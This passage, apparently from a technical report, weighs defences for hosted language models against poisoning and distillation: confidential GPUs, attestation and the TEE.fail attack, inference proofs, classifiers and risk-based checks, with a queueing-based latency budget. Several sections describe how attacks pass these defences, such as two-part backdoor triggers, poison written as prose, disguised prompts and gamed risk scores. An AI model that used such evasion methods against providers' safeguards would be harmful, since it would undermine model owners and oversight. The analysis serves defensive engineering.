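| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | About 3% |

The software explains much of this range. Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. In Asad and Grunseid's test with standard software, confidential mode reduced the share of time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57%. Their modified version moves the copy to a separate thread so that the rest of the program can continue.

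Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM and reduced it with a setting that stops the program from trying to overlap the work. Confidential throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. This is still 9% below the 4,522 the GPU reached in normal mode with overlapping, so the 1% in the table applies only to services that would not have used overlapping anyway.

Commands to the GPU are the other main source of delay. Each command took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, according to Asad and Grunseid. A 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM sent about 185 commands for each round of new tokens. The formula then predicts

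$$185 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\text{ ms}$$

The measured time per round rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. Serving programs can reduce this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands and submitting the whole sequence at once. In a test program that did so for every command, the increase in time per round fell from 141% to 4%.

The computation itself hardly slowed down. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, at 99.8% of its normal speed on the B300. But a faster GPU shortens *T* while the crossings take about as long as before, so the relative loss grows. The same model and serving program lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300. Most of these were single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

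### Spare capacity

In H100 tests that sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, Wang and colleagues reported that confidential mode raised the average time to first token by 21.8%, from 280 to 341 seconds. The server could complete only about 1.5 requests per second, so requests spent nearly all of that time in a queue, and the loss of throughput made that wait longer. The increase is therefore a poor guide to the delay confidential mode adds to a single request on a server with spare capacity.

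Confidential mode can add much more delay when a server is close to its limit. With 32 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median time to first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because only the confidential server had reached its limit. With 40 or 50 requests, both servers were near their limits, and the difference was 9.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity on similar systems, then testing with the service's own traffic.

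A loss of capacity may not show at all when demand is low. Yin and Wang sent 1.19 requests per second to a 120-billion-parameter model on a B300 and measured a difference of only 1.1% between running with and without confidential computing, because both modes could keep up with the requests.

Confidential mode can also delay the start of a new server. Loading the same 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with vLLM's standard loader and 8.4 seconds with a version Yin and Wang designed for confidential transfers. If demand exceeds a service's capacity by 20 requests a second until the new server is ready, the queue grows by 5,740 requests with the standard loader and 168 with Yin and Wang's. Attestation and key release add to the start-up time, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure either.

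### Several GPUs

A large model has to be divided among GPUs, which exchange results over a direct connection called NVLink. Chrapek and colleagues explain that NVLink on the H100 does not encrypt this traffic, so secure communication has to go through the host processor. Another option on Hopper GPUs is to give one customer an entire group of connected GPUs, which wastes capacity if the customer needs only some of them.

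Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this reduced the connection's speed by 10% to 18%, and the effect on the whole service depended on how much the GPUs had to communicate. Tensor parallelism, a common layout, divides every layer among several GPUs, which must combine their results before starting the next layer. They exchange results for many tokens at once while processing a prompt, but only for the newest token of each request while generating an answer.

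The relative loss is therefore greater for short answers. With 1,024 input tokens on eight B200s, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 7.0% for answers of 1,024. At 2,048 tokens, it was about 3% in repeated runs. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved this loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput.

The choice of layout matters most for long prompts with short answers. In further tests with 256-token answers, a model that used tensor parallelism lost 9.0% with 4,000 input tokens and 14.5% with 32,000. Another model's loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range, in a layout that gave each GPU whole requests and distributed only specialised parts of the model. A service whose traffic has long prompts and short answers, as in Anthropic's test of its first classifiers, could lose more than the 3% in the table unless it chooses its layout carefully.

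Training needs constant communication between GPUs. Confidential computing lengthened a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or by 13%. With an eight-bit number format, it lengthened the step by 24%, a result that Asad and Grunseid leave out of their headline range of 10% to 13%.

Attestation does not yet cover everything in a multi-GPU system. Fabric Manager, which runs on the host, decides which GPUs can communicate over a shared NVLink network. Yin and Wang note that a customer can check the GPUs and the state of their connections but cannot verify this software or the routing tables it sets. The customer still has to trust the operator for both.

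### Physical attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the latest protected virtual machines from Intel and AMD. They connected a device between a server's processor and its memory and used the encrypted traffic to recover secrets, including cryptographic signing keys. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on these virtual machines, and the researchers said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that their attack breaks it as well. If an attacker can forge attestation evidence, a key service may release a model's key to a machine that does not protect the model.

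Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

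An intruder cannot carry out this attack over the network, so confidential computing still protects against stolen administrator rights. It protects less well against the operator's own staff, who may have physical access to the machines. A model's owner can limit the risk by releasing keys only to data centres with strong physical security, but then has to trust the operator to maintain that security.

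### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof of correct inference would remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that this model produced the answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof with far less computation than running the model needs. The provider could no longer substitute a cheaper model unnoticed, and an intruder who altered the parameters could not produce a valid proof for the original commitment.

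Attestation shows which software a machine loaded, and it depends on the manufacturer's keys remaining secret. A proof shows that one answer is the correct result of the model's parameters, and it would remain valid even if an attacker had full control of the machine. But it does not hide the parameters or prompts from that attacker, so it cannot replace confidential computing as a defence against weight theft. A poisoned model's harmful answer can also have a valid proof, because the poisoned parameters do produce that answer.

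Generating the proof takes far longer than generating the answer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving times of just under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems may be faster, but even a one-minute proof would be too slow for the request path of a service that answers in 6.5 seconds.

A provider could instead send answers immediately and prove a random sample later. It would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the customer will check. If it used the wrong model for 1% of answers, a sample of 100 would expose it with probability

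$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

At 15 minutes each, the 100 proofs would take 25 hours of computing. They could catch a provider that regularly uses a cheaper model, but would probably miss a single altered answer.

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, so even an operator with full control of the hardware could not read the prompt. Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times ordinary computation and report that simple image classification takes minutes. Homomorphic encryption also does not prove that the machine performed the right computation.

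## The cases compared, with a worked latency and throughput budget

None of the defences in the eight cases stops both poisoning and extraction, and each misses some versions of the attack it targets, so a provider has to combine several. Some add a few milliseconds to each request, some use GPU capacity, and some take time only when a server starts.

| Case | What the check verifies | When | Attack it stops | Attack that passes | Measured cost |
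|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes and signatures | The file is unchanged and comes from the expected publisher | Collection, loading | Swapped images, replaced models | Text or models that were already harmful | 1.8 to 123 s to check a 14 GB model |
| Filters and scans against the 250 documents | Content of documents, behaviour of the finished model | Collection, before release | Gibberish documents, many fixed-trigger backdoors | Poison written as ordinary prose, two-part triggers | Not measured; a filter might take 0.26% to 2.6% of training computation |
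| Limits on API output | Which scores and settings a request asks for | Each request | Copying the last layer | Distillation from text | Delay not measured, probably negligible; customers lose features |
| Account linking and bound reasoning records | Which accounts belong together, and whether a record returns to its owner | Across accounts, each request | Much of the bulk extraction of reasoning | Distillation from final answers or purchased conversations | Delay not published; the classifier flags under 0.1% of legitimate requests |
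| Query monitoring and proof of work | How unusual an account's queries are | Over many requests from one account | Copying with artificial or unrelated images | Copying with ordinary queries | Ordinary customers wait 3% to 23% longer; throughput falls 54% to 88% if the extra models share the GPUs |
| Two-stage classifiers | Whether an exchange contains prohibited content | Each request | Requests for help with weapons; not tested on extraction | Exchanges that look harmless to the first stage | About 1% more computation (estimate), 0.05% of traffic refused |
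| Mutual TLS and access checks | Identity and permissions of each program | Each connection and call | An intruder moving between programs | Misuse of a program's own permissions | Up to 3% on 99th-percentile latency for encryption alone, 0.03 to 0.37 s with a mesh |
| Confidential computing | Hardware and software of the machine | Start-up, with protection while the model runs | A host administrator copying the parameters | Ordinary queries, flaws in the protected software, physical attacks | Under 1% to 39% of throughput for models that fit on one GPU |

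### Identity, content and time

Hashes, signatures, mutual TLS and attestation verify identity, but someone who publishes poisoned web pages or pays for access to distil a model doesn't need to fake an identity. Filters and classifiers judge content instead, but they make more mistakes and need more computation as the text gets longer. Limits on API output give every customer less information, so they don't require judging intent and add unusually little overhead. However, they only work where honest customers can do without that information.

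A gateway can check a single request within milliseconds, but Anthropic found most of the distillation campaigns only by comparing many accounts. That comparison does not delay customers, but it cannot withhold answers already sent. Proof of work is meant to use an account's history before the service releases each answer, and it adds the most overhead of any defence in the table because it needs extra models.

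A slow check adds little time per request if it runs only once and the server then handles many requests. At the slower of the two speeds measured on Sigstore's larger machine, checking a 140 GB model takes 118 seconds. If the server then runs for a week at eight requests a second, it handles about 4.8 million requests, so the check averages 0.02 milliseconds per request. A classifier that takes 65 milliseconds per request adds over 2,000 times as much.

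### What lost capacity does to delay

When a check takes GPU capacity, customers notice it through the queue. The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, and that one server handles them in order. It also assumes that the time each request needs follows an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. If the server can complete *μ* requests per second and *λ* arrive, the mean response time, including the wait, is

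$$T = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

The delay depends on spare capacity, the difference between the rate at which the server can complete requests and the rate at which it receives them. A small loss of total capacity can use up a large share of the spare capacity. The table shows a server that can complete 10 requests per second, first with no check, then with a 7% loss of capacity, and finally with a separate check that takes 5 milliseconds and uses no GPU time.

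| Arrivals per second | No check | 7% less capacity | Increase | Separate 5 ms check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 s | 0.23 s | 16% | 0.205 s |
| 8 | 0.50 s | 0.77 s | 54% | 0.505 s |
| 9 | 1.00 s | 3.33 s | 233% | 1.005 s |

If *ρ* is the share of capacity in use before the loss and *x* is the share lost, the relative increase is

$$\frac{x}{1-x-\rho}$$

At 93% utilisation the denominator is zero, and a service that was slow but stable starts to build a queue that never clears.

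A 7% loss is a realistic figure for confidential computing, close to the 7.6% that Zhu and colleagues measured on an H200.

To restore the original delay, the provider has to restore the original capacity, which takes

$$\frac{x}{1-x}$$

more hardware, whatever the load. For a 7% loss that is 7.5%. A provider with 100 identical servers would need 108, while one with a single server would have to buy a second. Without new hardware, a provider with eight arrivals per second would have to turn away 0.7 of them, or nearly 9% of its customers' requests, to get back to 0.50 seconds.

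Published overheads do not always use the same denominator. Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models at a fixed request rate, but they divide by the confidential throughput, so their figures measure the extra hardware a provider would need. The capacity losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The difference between the two measures grows with the size of the loss. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out of its memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced capacity by 31% to 41%.

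### How batched model servers depart from the formula

A language-model server processes requests in batches to increase throughput. In each round it produces a token for every request in the batch, and new requests can join between rounds. *Queueing Analysis of GPU-Based Inference Servers with Dynamic Batching* (Inoue, 2019) cites a test in which a GPU classified 476 images per second one at a time and 5,877 per second in batches of 64. Each batch took about 11 milliseconds, only five times as long as a single image. When more requests arrive, a batching server first fills larger batches, so its capacity rises with the load.

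Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, describe the time for one round with *X* requests in the batch as

$$T(X) = \alpha + X\delta$$

*α* is a fixed time per round, mostly for loading the model's parameters and starting the computation, and *δ* is the extra time per request. They found an *α* of 6.68 milliseconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100. Their other measurements imply a *δ* of about 0.15 milliseconds for prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 300. One request then takes 6.8 milliseconds per round, and 100 requests together take 21.7.

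Requests keep arriving while others are in progress, so slower rounds lead to larger batches, which slow the rounds further. As long as the batch is not full, the mean time per round is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda W}$$

where *W* is the total work that one request brings, about 45 milliseconds in this example. With at most 256 requests in a batch, the server could complete up to 18.8 requests per second. Suppose a security measure slows every part of the work enough to take away 7% of that. At 80% utilisation, the time per round rises from 21.0 to 26.9 milliseconds, or by 28%. That is about half the increase the simple formula predicts. At 50% utilisation the increase is 14%, close to the simple formula's 16%.

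The result changes if the measure adds only a fixed time to each round. One extra millisecond would lengthen rounds by 15% at any load below the batch limit but reduce maximum capacity by only about 2%. This fits Asad and Grunseid's finding that the fixed cost of sending commands to a confidential GPU matters less as batches grow. Users of a service like this would notice slower answers well before the provider ran short of capacity.

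Ramani and Tantawi's model predicted the average gap between tokens to within about 5% for the Llama model and the time to first token to within about 14%. They left out the test runs closest to saturation, where a loss of capacity does the most damage. They also assume that requests arrive independently, as the simple formula does. They note, based on a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, that real traffic is burstier, and their predictions are too low for bursty traffic.

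Long requests also increase delay. Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025), in *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, describe a queue in which a few requests take far longer than the rest. At 80% utilisation, the mean response time is 13 times the average processing time, compared with five times in the simple queue. With an average processing time of 0.1 seconds, that is 1.3 seconds instead of 0.5, and the standard formula for such queues gives 2.1 seconds after a 7% loss. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, found that limiting the length of a very small share of answers can shorten the queue considerably, although the customers who asked for those answers receive less text.

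A server can also run out of memory before it reaches the limit of its computing speed, because each request's key-value cache takes up memory. Mitzenmacher and Shahout put this cache at about 2.3 GB for a 512-token request to a model the size of GPT-3. A screening model stored on the same GPU leaves less memory for these caches, which reduces the maximum batch size even when the screening model is idle.

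The scheduler can matter more than any of the security measures. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) describes a scheduling method that splits long prompts so they do not interrupt answers already in progress. This method raised the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU by up to 2.6 times. A provider that does not yet use such scheduling could adopt it to recover a 7% loss without buying hardware.

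### A budget for one service

The hypothetical language-model service from the earlier examples has a time to first token of 500 milliseconds and then produces a token every 20 milliseconds. Suppose one group of GPUs processes the prompts and another generates the answers, as in some real services. If the first group behaves like the simple queue, with a capacity of 10 requests per second and eight arriving, the formula gives the same 500 milliseconds.

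The provider now adds the checks below. The capacity figures refer to the prompt-reading GPUs.

| Check | Added delay | Lost capacity | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission lookup on another machine | 5 ms | None | Assumption |
| Mutual TLS and access rules on six internal calls | 12 ms | None | 2 ms per call, within the measured range |
| Two-stage content screening | 3.6 ms on average | 1% more computation | 65 ms for the 5.5% of prompts that reach the second stage |
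| Confidential computing | Only through the queue | 7% | Close to the H200 measurement |
| Rate limits and output limits | Almost none | None | The gateway reads a counter and the request's settings |
| Model signature | None | None | 118 s when a server starts |
| Account linking | None | None | Runs later, on other machines |

The delays add up to about 21 milliseconds. The capacity losses multiply:

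$$10 \times 0.93 \times \frac{1}{1.01} \approx 9.21$$

With eight arrivals per second, the queue formula gives a mean time to first token of 0.83 seconds, and the separate delays bring it to 0.85 seconds. Lost capacity accounts for 94% of the total increase. With five arrivals per second, the time to first token would rise from 0.20 to 0.26 seconds, and the separate delays would account for about a third of the increase.

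The rest of the answer changes less. Zhu and colleagues' H100 figures imply that confidential mode would add 0.56 milliseconds per token, or 0.17 seconds over the remaining 299 tokens. At the higher load, the complete answer would take about 7.0 seconds instead of 6.5.

Adding 8.6% more prompt-reading GPUs would bring the queue back to 0.50 seconds. Offsetting the other 21 milliseconds as well would raise the increase to 9.5%. Buying hardware for the average load is risky because a busy hour can quickly use up the margin, as the table of queue delays shows. Ramani and Tantawi compared two programs that add and remove servers as demand changes. One predicted latency and missed its targets in 7 of 127 control cycles. The other was based only on throughput and used 4% to 28% fewer servers, but missed the targets in 27 of 128 cycles.

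### Costs that cannot be added

The budget combines figures from different machines, models and programs, so its total shows only the likely scale. Some published figures cannot be added in this way.

The reported percentages often have different baselines. The 3% for mutual TLS is a share of a response that included 200 milliseconds of simulated work, so it is at most about 7 milliseconds. Mutual TLS is therefore unlikely to add 3% to a response that takes 6.5 seconds. The 3.5% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system is a share of the computation the older classifiers used, not of the main model's. It is also wrong to add 99th-percentile delays from separate steps, because the same request is rarely among the slowest in every step.

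Even the ranking of products can change between tests. In the tests by Bremler Barr and colleagues, the Cilium mesh added 0.22 seconds to the 99th-percentile latency. *MANATEE* (2026), which describes a test platform for mobile-network software, reports that connections were faster through Cilium than without a mesh. Istio's sidecars added 60% to 75% there, which was still well under a millisecond.

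Load affects the comparison too. Wang and colleagues found that with 32 or 48 simultaneous requests, a 7-billion-parameter model produced its first token about 20% sooner in confidential mode, although its throughput was lower. Encryption does not speed up a model, so the two modes were probably forming their batches differently. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added 12 microseconds to each GPU command with one GPU and about 31 microseconds with eight. One of their early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload that really lost 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state. A provider needs to measure all its checks together, at its own busiest load.

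### Strict checks for everyone or only for risky requests

The budget already contains one decision based on risk, since the stronger classifier reads only the exchanges that the first stage escalates. Kramár and colleagues trace this approach to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures, in which a cheap first step discarded most of the image. Suppose the provider instead ran a full classifier on every exchange, at the 23.7% overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported for Anthropic's first version. Capacity would fall to

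$$\frac{10 \times 0.93}{1.237} \approx 7.5$$

requests per second. With eight arriving, the queue would grow by more than 1,700 requests an hour until customers gave up.

| | Full classifier on every exchange | Full classifier on escalated exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7.5 requests per second | 9.2 requests per second |
| Mean time to first token, 5 arrivals per second | 0.48 s | 0.26 s |
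| Mean time to first token, 8 arrivals per second | Grows without limit | 0.85 s |
| Extra hardware to restore the original capacity | 33% | 8.6% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because newer classifiers need less computation than the first version. But the gap would still be large for any check that uses a substantial model.

A provider can also set other checks by risk. It can ask for proof of identity only from accounts that show signs of resale, as Anthropic does, or give new accounts lower limits until they have a history. It can reuse recent access decisions for prompts while checking every attempt to change the training data. But it has to apply confidential computing by location, for example by using confidential mode in rented data centres and ordinary mode in its own. Every request uses the same parameters, so a single unprotected copy for low-risk customers would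 expose the whole model to that machine's administrator.

Selective checking misses attacks that look ordinary. Moonshot's forwarded customer requests came from people with real questions, and a risk score would probably have placed most of them in the lowest category. Attackers can also disguise their prompts. Cunningham and colleagues describe testers who hid a prohibited question by scattering its words across several functions in code, so that no single part looked suspicious. In tests with two such disguises, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% and 49%. Having to disguise every prompt would therefore leave a distiller with worse training data, but this would not affect distillers whose prompts already look normal.

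Attackers can target the risk score itself. They can open accounts early and use them harmlessly until they count as trusted, or send test prompts to find out what triggers the stricter checks. Honest customers whose work resembles an attack would repeatedly face those checks and get slower answers than everyone else.

The provider can recover part of what it gives up by running the full check on a small random sample of low-risk requests. At a rate of 1%, the chance of checking at least one request from an account that sends 670, the average in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, is

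$$1-0.99^{670} \approx 99.9\%$$

Running the full check on this sample would use about 0.24% more computation at the older classifier's overhead. Attackers cannot avoid the sample by keeping a low risk score, because they cannot predict which requests the provider will check. The provider can also use the sample to estimate how much the lighter checks miss, though only for attacks that the full check can recognise.
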